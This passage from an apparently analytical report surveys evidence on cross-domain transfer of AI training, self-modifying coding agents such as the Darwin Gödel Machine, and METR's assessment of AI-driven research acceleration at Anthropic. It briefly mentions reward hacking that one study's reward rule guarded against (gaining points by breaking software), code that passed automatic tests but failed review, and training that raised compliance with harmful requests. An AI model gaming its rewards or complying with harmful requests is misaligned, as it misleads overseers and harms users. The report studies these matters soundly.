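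The gains outside mathematics are probably smaller than they appear in the table. Two-thirds of the improvement from reinforcement learning in the second row comes from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the same original model in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, it scored 54.3% on that test, and 66.1% after reinforcement learning on the same mathematical data. The original model could probably already do much of the planning, but gave its answers in a form that the first scoring program didn't accept.

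Answer format often complicates these experiments, because a model can score higher just by learning to present its answers correctly. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a small model was trained to find mathematical counterexamples, and its score on a standard mathematics test rose from 13% to 65%. On school arithmetic, where it already presented its answers correctly, its score rose only from 83% to 88%.

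### Whether fine-tuning really transfers less

Two 2026 studies suggest that earlier comparisons of reinforcement learning and fine-tuning trained the fine-tuned models too little. Many researchers had concluded from these comparisons, such as Huan and colleagues', that reinforcement learning teaches models general skills while fine-tuning only makes them memorise.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 20,000 mathematical examples. After one pass through the data, transfer to other domains was weak, a familiar result. They then continued to eight passes. Several scores outside mathematics fell at first, recovered, and ended above where they had started. Coding rose from 37.5% to 55.1% and graduate-level science from 44.1% to 63.3%.

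*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on a similar amount of data. Reinforcement learning gave the model eight attempts at each problem, while fine-tuning usually supplies one worked solution. When the researchers increased the fine-tuning examples from about 15,000 to 138,000 to match, fine-tuning did as well as reinforcement learning on twelve kinds of reasoning outside mathematics. It did slightly better with a mixture of examples from two models. The larger dataset contained more of the rare solution methods, and the model used those methods on the non-mathematical tests.

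Ren and colleagues also trained the model only on Countdown, a simple arithmetic game. Its coding score rose from 37.5% to 43.8% and its science score from 44.1% to 53.0%. Countdown contains no chemistry or programming, so the model must have learned working habits such as checking a result and going back when an approach fails. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) also reports that a working habit transferred between domains. Models that learned to use a teacher's feedback in mathematics used feedback better in coding, and vice versa.

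These results are the best experimental support for Soares's idea that many tasks teach the same lessons about thinking. Ren and colleagues also report that stronger models gained more from the same examples, while weaker ones copied the length of the reasoning without its benefits. If that pattern continues, transfer could become more important as AI improves. But the training also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

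### Domains that need their own data

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, widened the comparison to six domains: mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do without running it, and answering questions about tables. For each domain, they trained separate copies of two Qwen models on 3,000 problems. The models improved at mathematics, coding and science even when trained on a different domain, but improved substantially at each of the other three only when trained on that domain. In mathematics and coding, training on other domains raised scores much more on easy tests than on hard ones.

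Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found the same asymmetry in a smaller Qwen model, with 5,000 training problems from each of four domains. The table gives the gains in percentage points:

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
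| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on logic improved the model's mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics hardly improved its logic scores. The science results are harder to interpret because the model started at around 10% on a test where guessing would score 25%. After mathematical training it still scored below 20%, so it may have learned only to pick one of the options.

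Both groups suspect the asymmetry comes from pretraining. The web is full of mathematics and code, so a model already has a lot of ability in those subjects, and almost any further training brings it out. Cheng, Hao and colleagues mention that some models, Qwen in particular, get better at mathematics even when the rewards are random, which supports this explanation. Most of the experiments described here used Qwen models, so a rise in their mathematics scores is weak evidence that the training domain taught them anything.

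Cheng, Huang and colleagues checked how much of the improvement was new. They gave Qwen3-14B up to 1,024 attempts at each problem from a 2024 mathematics competition:

| Problems solved | Original model | After reinforcement learning on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| On one attempt | 16% | 33% |
| At least once in 1,024 attempts | 90% | 83% |

Training doubled the model's success rate on a single attempt, but given enough attempts, the original model could solve slightly more problems than the trained one. Training had mostly made the model more likely to use effective approaches it could already produce. However, on a task that the original model almost never solved, training raised the 1,024-attempt score from 34% to 51%. Across six tests, about 13% of the trained model's answers also used a strategy that hadn't appeared in 16 attempts by the original.

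If transfer works mainly by improving this choice, it can spread widely across subjects that pretraining covered and still do little for a skill that pretraining left out. For example, a habit of checking its work helps a model answer a chemistry question if it learned the relevant chemistry in pretraining, but doesn't supply missing knowledge of how a frightened patient usually reacts to a needle.

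### Losses in other domains

Training in one subject can also make a model worse at another. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%. When they trained on mathematics first, the science score reached 40.8%. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that training on harder mathematical problems, rather than a mixture of easy and hard ones, improved results in mathematics but lowered the score on an easy coding test from 82.3% to 73.1%.

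The same training can also affect two models differently. Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave Huan and colleagues' mathematical problems to Qwen3-14B and to Google's Gemma-3-12B:

| Score before and after (%) | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| Planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
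| Following instructions | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

Gemma gained only two points in mathematics, so there was little improvement that could carry over to other domains, and some of its other changes may be noise. Qwen's results are more informative. Its ability to follow instructions fell by almost seven points, whereas it had risen slightly in the 2025 experiment. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), reinforcement learning on mathematics also lowered the average score outside mathematics, and the gap widened as training went on, though the loss was only 0.3 points after the first 100 steps.

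Results from larger models are more encouraging. *ROSS* (2026) reports that retraining a 35-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone improved every score measured outside mathematics, but retraining it on code barely raised its mathematics average, from 74.2% to 75.0%.

### A large model and longer tasks

Most of these experiments used small models and short questions with a definite answer. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) came closer to current practice in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They work at Surge AI, which supplies training data to AI developers and so has an interest in the result. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming tasks written by experts. The model then improved on all six outside coding benchmarks. On one, which involves adding new features to existing software, its score rose from 31.0%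 to 43.4%. On another, made up of projects that take AI agents hours, it completed 5 of 20 projects, up from 1 before the training, though no training task was nearly as long.

The original model's failures were mostly near misses. In the median failed attempt at adding a feature, it passed 86% of the tests. After training, it more often covered the whole specification, tested its work against the original request, and avoided breaking what already worked. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the necessary knowledge and learned how to finish a job.

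These results all show transfer from one coding task to another. The same group reports one case of wider transfer, in which training on long office tasks with no software engineering raised a model's score on a hard programming benchmark from 20.5% to 26.3%. Carefulness is useful in any long task, so gains could plausibly spread between desk jobs this way. None of these studies tested whether carefulness also helps robots.

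### Systems that improve themselves

In all these experiments, people chose the training. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead let an AI agent change its own code. They began with a simple programming agent built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool to run commands and one to edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from its archive and had it study its failed attempts, propose a new feature, and write that feature into its own code. The new version then took a programming test. It joined the archive if it could still edit code, even if it scored worse, because a later version might build on it.

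The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which uses real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. Its new features, such as better editing tools and a way to review its own solutions, also helped with other language models and on other coding benchmarks. A comparison system that used the original agent to make every change did worse, so the agent's improvements also made it better at improving itself. But the agent's underlying language model never changed, and all the evidence of transfer was within programming.

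The feedback works because rewriting an agent is a programming task. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that an agent that got better at poetry would not necessarily get better at editing its own code. Their successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine can therefore also rewrite the part of itself that decides what to change. It matched the earlier system on Polyglot and also improved at predicting whether conferences would accept papers and at designing rewards for simulated robots.

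The researchers then used agents developed on tasks involving papers and robots to improve a grader of Olympiad mathematics solutions. The agents were still effective at this new task, and nearly all the benefit came from the part that makes improvements, which had acquired a memory and a way to track performance. This result gives some support to Forethought's claim that learning methods transfer better than skills, though the system still needed scored examples of mathematics grading. The researchers again kept the language model fixed, and they say they have not established that improvement can accelerate itself.

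Other successors have stayed closer to programming. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent partly by its descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a software problem.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) is used to improve AI infrastructure. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. AlphaEvolve found a faster method for a calculation used in training Gemini, which cut total training time by about 1%. Faster training can help with every subject in the training data, so this kind of gain spreads without skill transferring from one subject to another. However, AlphaEvolve can improve only things that can be scored automatically.

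### Possible causes of uneven progress

In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner gives four reasons why AI may stay uneven. She works at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

Some tasks are easier to check than others. A program can check a mathematical answer in a moment, but it may take years to find out whether a business strategy was good. Some work also depends on context that is hard to write down. A colleague of Toner's manages grants through several awkward university systems, and has to know which guidance is out of date and whom to ask for an exception. In some settings, such as military work, adversaries try to make the AI fail. Other work is physical, even some that looks as if it could be done remotely. A senior chemist can advise a laboratory by video call, but he relies on decades of handling equipment.

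In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of checkability by training copies of Qwen3-4B on 5,000 prompts each. A program checked the final answers to mathematics problems, while a second AI model trained on human preferences scored whole responses to open-ended requests.

| Score (%) | Original | Mathematics, checked by a program | Open-ended requests, scored by a model |
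|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

Training on checkable questions improved conversation, but only about half as much as training on conversation did. More of it didn't help, since another model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions scored just 30.3%. This supports Toner's first cause. It also suggests a partial remedy, which is to use a learned scorer in place of an exact check. The remedy is limited, however, because another AI model judged the conversations, and a response that people or models like is not necessarily good advice, just as an appealing business strategy can still lose money.

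The ease of checking doesn't explain all of the unevenness. Cheng, Hao and colleagues had automatic rewards in all six of their domains, but performance in three of them still improved little with training in other domains. After training on all six, their larger model solved 86% of problems on a mathematics test and 8% of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI, although a program can check the answers to both. Exact checks seem to make it possible to train in a domain, but someone still has to supply the problems. The quality of the check also matters. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) attributes smaller gains in coding than in mathematics partly to software tests that a faulty program can pass.

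Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that the main cause of uneven progress is training data, which is missing from Toner's list. People's writing records their conclusions but much less of how they noticed a mistake or changed their minds, so models learn those abilities poorly. When Mineault and colleagues asked leading models for an app to practise chess endgames, the models wrote sophisticated software but filled it with impossible positions, which they didn't check with the chess software they had already loaded. The researchers propose training models on recordings of people thinking aloud, eye movements and brain activity. That may help but may not be necessary, since Mehta and colleagues used ordinary programming tasks and well-designed rewards to teach a model to check its work more carefully.

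None of these experiments tests Toner's other three causes, and automated AI research would probably do less about them. Researchers can build better scorers and more training problems on a computer, but a university has to give access to its grant systems, and a robot has to handle the equipment. Adversaries also adapt, so a system that resists this year's attacks may fail next year.

### Training one domain at a time

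Toner also gives the standard reply to her argument, which she thinks might be right: once AI can do AI research, it can work on whatever it is still bad at. This reply doesn't depend on transfer, because if automated researchers write good training problems for a hundred weak domains, a model can improve in all of them even if no domain helps any other. Progress would then be broad in the way Epoch AI's contingent reading describes, with each gain coming from separate work.

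One model can absorb training in several domains at once. Cheng, Hao and colleagues mixed problems from all six, and the resulting model did as well as the specialised copies or better. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the order and the mixture mattered a great deal:

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each domain | 82.8% | 38.3% | 88.1% |
| One model, all three mixed | 80.4% | 40.0% | 95.4% |
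| One model, science then mathematics then logic | 78.2% | 27.0% | 63.8% |

Developers who add domains one after another may therefore have to keep training on the old ones, so each addition would require more training than the last. The studies mixed only a few domains, so they don't show whether hundreds would interfere with one another.

The computing for experiments of this size is cheap. Yin and colleagues needed about three hours on eight graphics chips for each model. Cheng, Hao and colleagues used 160 chips for three days, or 11,520 chip-hours, which would cost about $35,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. Preparing the problems was harder for them. They started with 685,000 and kept 92,000 after removing duplicates, faulty answers and questions that were too easy or apparently impossible. They kept only 3,600 of the 232,000 science problems.

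Longer tasks need more expert labour. If each of the 232 work activities in the US government database needed 1,700 tasks, as many as Mehta and colleagues used for programming, and each task took an expert a week to write, as long as an engineer at Mechanize takes to build an environment, the total would be 394,400 weeks of work. That is about 8,200 years, which would cost around $2 billion at $250,000 a year. The real figure could easily be ten times higher or lower, but the largest AI companies could probably afford it, and it would cost far less if automated researchers wrote most of the tasks.

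Deciding what to reward is the harder problem. Mehta and colleagues gave the model partial credit for each new requirement it met, but cancelled the whole reward if it broke a feature that had worked before. Without that rule, the model could have gained points by damaging the software. They knew which features to protect because programmers had already written tests for them. A hospital ward has no such tests, so someone who knows nursing would have to say which shortcuts harm patients. Some of that harm appears only weeks later, however fast the automated researchers work.

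## Measured effects on AI research, other work and the economy

If AI is speeding up its own development, the effect should appear first inside the companies that build it. If the gains spread, they should then appear in other kinds of work and eventually in national statistics. So far the best evidence of acceleration comes from inside one company.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

That evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For eleven weeks from August to October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free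 use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the staff did not ask to try unreleased models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR said it would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3x or 3x.

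The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. This is the problem described earlier, that the index's units depend on the choice of curve.

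Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic's progress may also have slowed for a time before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger than it is.

METR also based its judgement on other evidence, most of which isn't public. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

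Readers therefore have to trust METR more than METR thinks ideal. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that team member's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, AI would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, and other causes would explain the rest. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not one of those causes. Hiring may have been one, since one researcher called it probably the biggest factor. METR thinks such factors mattered more in late 2025 than they do now.

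AI has mainly helped people do research. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more ideas. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though staff described "signs of life".

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. METR ruled out extra computing for *training*, but experiments need computing as well, and a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which

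software progress = labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45.

If AI doubles the effective labour and the company doubles its research computing to match, progress doubles. The extra labour alone would have raised progress by only 46%, so Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the increase.

His argument relies on what Anthropic had reason to do, so a direct measurement of the company's research computing could overturn it. Arguably, AI also caused the extra spending by making the chips more valuable. But in a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips, only the effect of the labour would remain.

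Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year. This is evidence against the expectation that a shortage of experiments would be holding research back by now. It is much weaker evidence about research at ten times the old speed, since bottlenecks matter more as everything else gets faster. A doubled pace also doesn't establish that the reinvestment multiplier is above 1, because a process can get a large boost from its own output and still level off.

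### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a two-part threshold for dramatic acceleration (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI doing research rather than from more computing or other inputs.

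In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet this threshold. On November 9, in a document about its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, it said that the model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the research is going.

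Anthropic's announcement is therefore mostly a forecast, so it doesn't count as a second measurement that agrees with METR's. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks its findings show that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. But the two comparisons aren't quite the same. METR estimated how progress on well-specified tasks compared with one earlier period, while the threshold compares progress in overall capabilities with the fastest earlier rate.

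METR also criticised Anthropic's public report in August for describing the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in a private version was just below two, and the company thought that more than two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

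A similar disagreement arose earlier, when METR reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

### Choosing experiments

Research also requires deciding which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this skill separately from coding. Its eight open-ended AI research tasks cover subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. In each task, the person or model being tested describes an experiment, an AI coding agent carries it out, and the results inform the next experiment. Everyone uses the same coding agent. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one graphics chip.

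Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. A model that matches that attempt's score with half the chip time counts as twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

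The trend is steeper than METR's. Frontier models' efficiency at matching a good result has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. If that carried over to real research, it would ease the shortage of experiments that some economists expect, because each hour of chip time would produce more. But the quality of the models' final results has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration.

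Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. The experts invented nothing new either, so this may reflect the tasks more than the models. People did keep one advantage, in that the best of them first measured how much a result varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

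TasteVal leaves out choosing which problems are worth solving, coordinating with colleagues, and running experiments on large clusters of chips. It also gives the model a quick, reliable score to aim at. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld that score on four tasks, the efficiency of two models fell by about half, though four tasks are too few to rule out chance. Real research often has no such score, and researchers have to decide what to measure.

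Models do less well when they have to judge research ideas in advance. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for agreement among researchers. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the researchers' choices may not have been right. Still, a model can be better than experts at planning experiments on a given problem but worse at choosing the problem.

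### More code and faster research

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of their job, so this doesn't mean that they did eight times as much research. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much more research the increase does imply.

He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps with nothing else, that new code is as useful per line as old code, and that researchers divide their time in whatever way most advances their research. In the simplest version, research output rises by

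8^0.5 = 2.83,

where 8 is the increase in code and 0.5 is the share of time that coding used to take.

Surprisingly, the answer depends very little on how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work, such as thinking and discussion:

| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Speed-up in coding per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Increase in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
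| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers move their time away from coding. An eightfold increase in code then implies that AI has made coding enormously faster, which frees a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend most of their day on it, so a modest speed-up is enough to produce eight times as much. The two effects almost cancel out. (They do so because the increase happens to be close to eight. With a very different increase in code, the elasticity would matter more.)

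Kwa's assumptions about the value of the code are more doubtful. AI may write longer code to do the same thing. In an earlier METR trial, developers added about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the estimate is very rough. Correcting for this, and for AI helping less with important code, lowers Kwa's figure to about 2. Researchers also produce code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks, and some may write more code because it has become fun.

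These corrections multiply. If AI code is twice as long as it needs to be, and half of what remains is nearly worthless, useful code has only doubled. The same formula then gives an increase in research output by a factor of about 1.4. Kwa thinks such large corrections are unlikely and estimates a factor of about 2.5, but he says some of his colleagues disagree.

Faster researchers don't speed up AI progress by the same factor either, because they share a limited supply of computing. By Greenblatt's formula, researchers who are 2.83 times as productive make software progress only 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace through labour alone would require them to be about 3.5 times as productive. The published figures for Anthropic shrink as they get closer to actual progress:

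| What someone estimated | Increase | Period |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster staff feel at their own work | 12 times | October 2026 |
| Code per contributor | 8 times | Second quarter of 2026 |
| How much more staff think they produce | 4 times | March 2026 |
| Researchers' output (Kwa) | 2.5 times | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks (METR) | 2 times | October 2026 |

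The dates and methods differ, and the first figure comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to the fourfold estimate, gives a best guess that AI was speeding up labour by only about 1.55 times. Despite these caveats, using the figure for code or for personal speed as a measure of AI progress would overstate that progress several times over.

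### Trials with software developers

METR's best-known trial shows that people can misjudge how AI affects their speed. In early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task done by experienced open-source developers. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2025) also gave an AI agent some of the same tasks to do alone. Its code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review, because it is easier to test automatically whether code runs than whether a project would want it.

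Those results are now out of date. METR (2026) reported new data in February suggesting that AI had started to make developers faster. But by then the method had become unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Developers who still agree to do so probably gain less from AI than those who refuse, so a trial that leaves out the second group would underestimate the benefit.

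METR has since relied more on surveys. In May 2026, it asked people separately how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable their work had become (METR, 2026). The answers can differ because someone may use AI to finish more small tasks that have little value. Kwa cites an average self-reported gain of around twofold from METR's surveys. The earlier trial is a good reason to discount such figures, though its participants had much less experience with AI than people have now.

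### Consultants, freelancers and pupils

The term "jagged frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), a study in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave realistic tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and let a random selection of them use GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, such as developing an idea for a new shoe, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of more than 40% higher quality.

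The researchers had chosen another task to be outside the model's abilities. The consultants had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with details from interviews to advise a company. Those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. The model gave plausible but wrong advice, and many consultants accepted it.

Current models could probably solve that problem, so the study doesn't show where the frontier lies today. It does show that an AI that helps people with most of their tasks can make them worse at the rest if they can't tell which tasks it does well. An average across all consulting tasks would have hidden this effect.

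Whole projects are a harder test than single tasks. For the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues tested AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects had taken professionals about 29 hours on average. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI agent's version. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

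That figure is more than a year old and is weak evidence about current models. By the end of August 2026, the best models were about level with skilled generalists on long software and freelance projects, according to the four-axis version of Epoch AI's index. But the axis for these projects combines the two kinds of work, so fast progress in software could hide slow progress in architecture. The all-or-nothing scoring also means a model could improve a great deal before its acceptance rate rises.

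Some of the best recent trials outside office work are in teaching, and their results conflict. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* (Google DeepMind, June 2026) reports that eight weeks of teacher-led work with an AI tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, August 2026) studied an online learning programme with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee schools. The gains were small, similar to those from the programme without the tutor, and pupils seldom used it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) found that access to an AI tutor at an American university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

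We can't use these trials to rank the products, because the tutors, pupils and subjects all differed. But a model that explains algebra well may still fail to teach it if pupils ignore it or let it do their thinking for them. Making AI better at mathematics wouldn't necessarily solve either problem.

### Productivity, jobs and revenue

American output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026) in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years. These figures don't show that AI has begun to speed up productivity growth across the whole economy.

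AI has affected the economy more through companies' spending on it than through productivity. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. The effect is this small partly because the country imports much of the equipment. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". Spending on data centres shows that investors expect AI to be useful, but it would raise GDP in the same way even if they were wrong.

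The effects on jobs are also small overall, but concentrated in certain kinds of work. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, about 5,000 a month. Goldman thinks AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, but estimates that construction jobs tied to data centres are 319,000 above trend.

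Layoffs are a rough measure, because a company can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or can stop hiring without laying anyone off. Still, all the affected occupations involve work that people do on a computer and that has many examples online. This fits the view that AI's abilities depend on training data, but it also fits the simpler explanation that companies find it easier to change how they produce advertisements than how they run a hospital.

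Revenue shows how much customers are willing to pay for AI, whatever they use it for. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold early in 2026. That acceleration may not have lasted. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026, down from 144% in the quarter before, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (Fortune, November 2026). A rate of 47% a quarter is still more than fourfold a year, but growth slowed in the same months in which METR found research speeding up.

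### Slow adoption and missing ability

Economic statistics can look the same whether few people use AI or AI can do little of their work. Suppose that AI could save half the hours in any office, but only 4% of offices use it. Total hours fall by 2%, just as they would if every office used AI but it saved only 2% of the hours. In the first case, wider adoption alone could change the economy enormously within a few years, while in the second, a change that large would require better models.

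Looking only at the offices that use AI would separate the two cases, because those offices save 50% in one and 2% in the other. But companies that adopt a tool early tend to be those it suits best. A trial that assigns the tool at random avoids this problem, as long as it also records whether people used it. In Tennessee, people mostly didn't use the tutor, so the small gains there are weak evidence of how good it was.

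The two explanations can also be hard to separate in principle, since missing ability is often why adoption is slow. A company may ignore an AI that can do nine steps of a process if it would still have to hire someone to do the tenth. A survey would record this as low adoption, and the company might say it hadn't found a use for AI. If AI then became able to do the tenth step, use could rise suddenly, although the other nine abilities hadn't changed.

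Delays also make the measurements harder to interpret. Anthropic's staff can use a model before its public release, and some models are never released. Other businesses then need time to test a new model and reorganise work around it. National statistics for late 2026 therefore partly reflect the use of models that AI researchers had stopped using months before.

### Whether the gains have spread

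METR dates the acceleration from October 2025, so any effects on other fields have had about a year to appear. In that time, AI solved famous mathematical problems at an unprecedented rate and caught up with professional forecasters. But mathematics is one of the subjects that companies train their models for most heavily, so progress there doesn't show that faster AI research also improves AI in fields that get little attention. There are too few measurements of household robots to compare their progress before and after October 2025.

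The economy as a whole shows no faster gains so far, but this is weak evidence against the assumption that AI gains spread to every domain at once. If AI had been adding a quarter of a percentage point a year to productivity growth, and faster research immediately doubled that contribution in every industry, growth would rise by only another quarter of a point. After one year, that increase would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in the figures.

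The scenario in which AI improves in every domain together also hasn't been properly tested, because it begins with AI taking over research, and people still direct the research at Anthropic. The evidence so far rules out only the idea that an early, partial acceleration of research is enough to transform most work within months. It is about equally consistent with gains reaching other work later and with lasting limits on their spread. Repeating the Remote Labor Index with each new model, and publishing separate results for architecture, animation and data analysis, would help distinguish these two possibilities sooner than waiting for the productivity figures.

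## Expert surveys, forecasts and past predictions

No one can yet measure what happens once AI has taken over most AI research, so any forecast of dates has to rely on judgement. AI researchers know the technology but few have practice in forecasting, while professional forecasters usually have that practice but know less about AI. Several predictions from both groups can now be checked against what happened.

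### What researchers said about an intelligence explosion

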